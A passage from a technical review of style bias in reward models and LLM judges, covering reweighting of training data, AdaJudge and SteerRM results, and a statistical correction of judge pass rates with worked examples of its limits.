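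A target specifies the desired changes in loss, here an increase on Easy and a decrease on Hard. The method solves for the smallest set of changes to the pairs' weights that should produce them, and a new model trains on the reweighted pairs. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the method swaps the labels of the two responses.

Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell by almost as much and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The new model therefore relies less on style but is no better at finding errors. In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy were both about 66% after the change, while in code Hard accuracy stayed at 29%.

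The new weights also lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the part of RM-Bench that checks whether a reward model prefers an answer to an unnecessary refusal. *Patterning in Practice* traces most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had treated these pairs as examples of length bias, cut their average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on Hard.

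A second target, with separate goals for chat, code, maths and the two kinds of safety question, nearly eliminated this side effect. But it reduced performance more than the first target did on RewardBench 2, whose questions were not used to compute the weights.

### Changing how a reward model reads a response

With AdaJudge, Miao and colleagues changed the part of the reward model that turns a text into a score and kept the training pairs the same. For each prompt, a small network sets the mix of the usual last-token score and two scores based on averages over the text.

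The next table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a model with the same base and training pairs. For the two AdaJudge rows, the comparison model scores only the last token. The SteerRM figures come from *Patterning in Practice*. SteerRM suppresses a reward model's internal features that respond to Markdown, without retraining the model.

| Method and model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Other test |
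|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, three goals, Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 (RewardBench 2) |
| Reweighting, fifteen goals, Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 (RewardBench 2) |
| SteerRM, Tulu-3-8B | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | not reported |
| AdaJudge, Phi-3.5-mini | +13.1 | +5.8 | −13.6 | +4.3 (JudgeBench) |
| AdaJudge, Qwen3-8B | +0.4 | +2.9 | +8.2 | +2.9 (JudgeBench) |

In the first three rows, style has less influence and accuracy on Normal shows almost no change. AdaJudge improved Normal accuracy on both models, so it finds somewhat more errors, but its effect on style bias is inconsistent. Its gain on Hard for Qwen3-8B doesn't depend on the new design, because averaging over all tokens did as well (43.6% against AdaJudge's 43.0%). The gains on JudgeBench amount to 10 to 15 of its 350 pairs.

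The developers used RM-Bench both to set the goals of the reweighting and to measure its success, so the first two rows are not independent tests. They had also looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing the goals, so the reweighting could reduce performance on unfamiliar questions more than these results show. The weights helped related models without being recalculated. The three-goal version raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

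None of these methods comes close to the best second-generation Skywork reward model on Normal or Hard. According to *Patterning in Practice*, the model's developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Better training data can evidently improve both abilities at once, but few other developers could match that scale.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Evaluators who can measure a judge's mistakes can correct a model's score without changing the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

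Suppose that a judge marks each response as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the share that is truly correct, q₁ the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. As in the scoring of constraints, the pass rate is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A lenient judge might accept 95% of correct responses but reject only 50% of incorrect ones. If it passes 77% of a model's responses, the corrected estimate of the share that are correct is (0.77 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.27/0.45, or 60%. Out of 100 responses, the judge passed 57 of the 60 correct ones and 20 of the 40 incorrect ones. With these error rates, the raw pass rate overstates the accuracy of any model that is less than about 91% correct.

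Dividing by the denominator restores the true difference between two models, but it also magnifies any sampling error. The correction works far better with a good judge because the magnification is smaller. For Gemma-4-31B, the magnification would be almost ninefold when the model checked constraints in whole documents and about 2.5-fold when it saw only the relevant text.

The two error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues include its uncertainty in the variance of the estimate:

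Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the calibration set. Suppose the lenient judge marks 1,000 responses and people check another 200, of which 120 are correct. The 95% margin of error is about 3 points for the raw pass rate of 77% and about 12 points for the corrected rate of 60%. Using only the human marks on those 200 responses, without the judge, would have given a margin of 7 points.

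If a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect responses, the formula can beat human marking alone only when that accuracy is above about 85%, even if the judge marks unlimited responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

They also tested the correction on the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treating people's votes as the truth. They estimated the judge's error rates from a random tenth of each model's comparisons and applied the correction to the rest. Over 100 such splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

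### Where one shared correction fails

The method would take the least work if one calibration set could serve every model under test. The formula allows for models that are correct more or less often than the calibration responses, but a simpler correction that subtracts the judge's average overestimate does not. If only half of the calibration responses are correct, the lenient judge passes 72.5% of them, an overestimate of 22.5 points. Subtracting that from 77% gives 54.5% instead of the true 60%.

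However, the formula assumes that q₀ and q₁ are the same for every model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that length or style can break this assumption, and the tests with rewritten responses suggest that they often will. A model that writes longer or more confident responses may have a lower q₀ than other models.

Suppose that model A gets 60% of its answers right and writes plainly, so the judge rejects 80% of its incorrect answers. Model B gets only 50% right, but it is more polished and the judge rejects only half of its errors. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. Their pass rates are

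A: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%

B: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 72.5%.

The worse model, B, leads by 7.5 points. A calibration set with equal numbers of responses from both models would give a combined q₀ of about 63%. Using that value for both puts A at 49% and B at 61%, which widens the false lead to almost 13 points. No shared values of q₀ and q₁ could restore the right order, because the formula would apply the same increasing linear function to both pass rates and so preserve their order. Correcting each model with its own error rates recovers the true scores, which are 0.45/0.75, or 60%, for A and 0.225/0.45, or 50%, for B.

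These rates are invented, but the problem would arise in any comparison where one model's errors are harder for the judge to detect. The Chatbot Arena experiment doesn't test for this problem because each model had its own calibration sample.

### What to do with human checks for each model

To estimate separate error rates, people must check a sample of each model's responses, and the formula may then no longer be the best choice. If the sample is random, its share of correct responses differs from that of the model's other responses only by chance, so the simpler subtraction is also valid. The table gives the expected estimates for A and B with their 95% margins, again with 1,000 responses marked by the judge and 200 more checked by people.

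| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 65% ± 3 | 72.5% ± 3 |
| Formula, each model's own error rates | 60% ± 7 | 50% ± 13 |
| Subtraction of each model's own average overestimate | 60% ± 5 | 50% ± 7 |
| The 200 human checks alone | 60% ± 7 | 50% ± 7 |

When combined with the human checks by subtraction, the judge adds useful information about A but none about B, whose errors it catches only half the time. The margin of error on the ten-point gap between the models is about 9 points with subtraction and 15 with the formula. In this example, 200 checks per model are barely enough to show which is better.

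Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest an option that takes less work, which is to group responses by a feature such as length, then estimate and correct the error rates within each group. Models could then share a calibration set, provided that the judge errs equally often on each model's responses of a given length. But if B's advantage comes from a confident tone, grouping by length won't remove it.

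Every version of the correction treats the human marks as correct, but people miss polished errors too. If the checkers missed two-fifths of the errors that the judge had accepted from B, B's corrected score would be 60%, the same as A's.

Even an accurate correction applies only to an average. It estimates how many of B's passing answers are wrong but doesn't identify them, so best-of-n sampling can still select a wrong answer and training can still reward one. Both uses need a judge or reward model that makes fewer mistakes.
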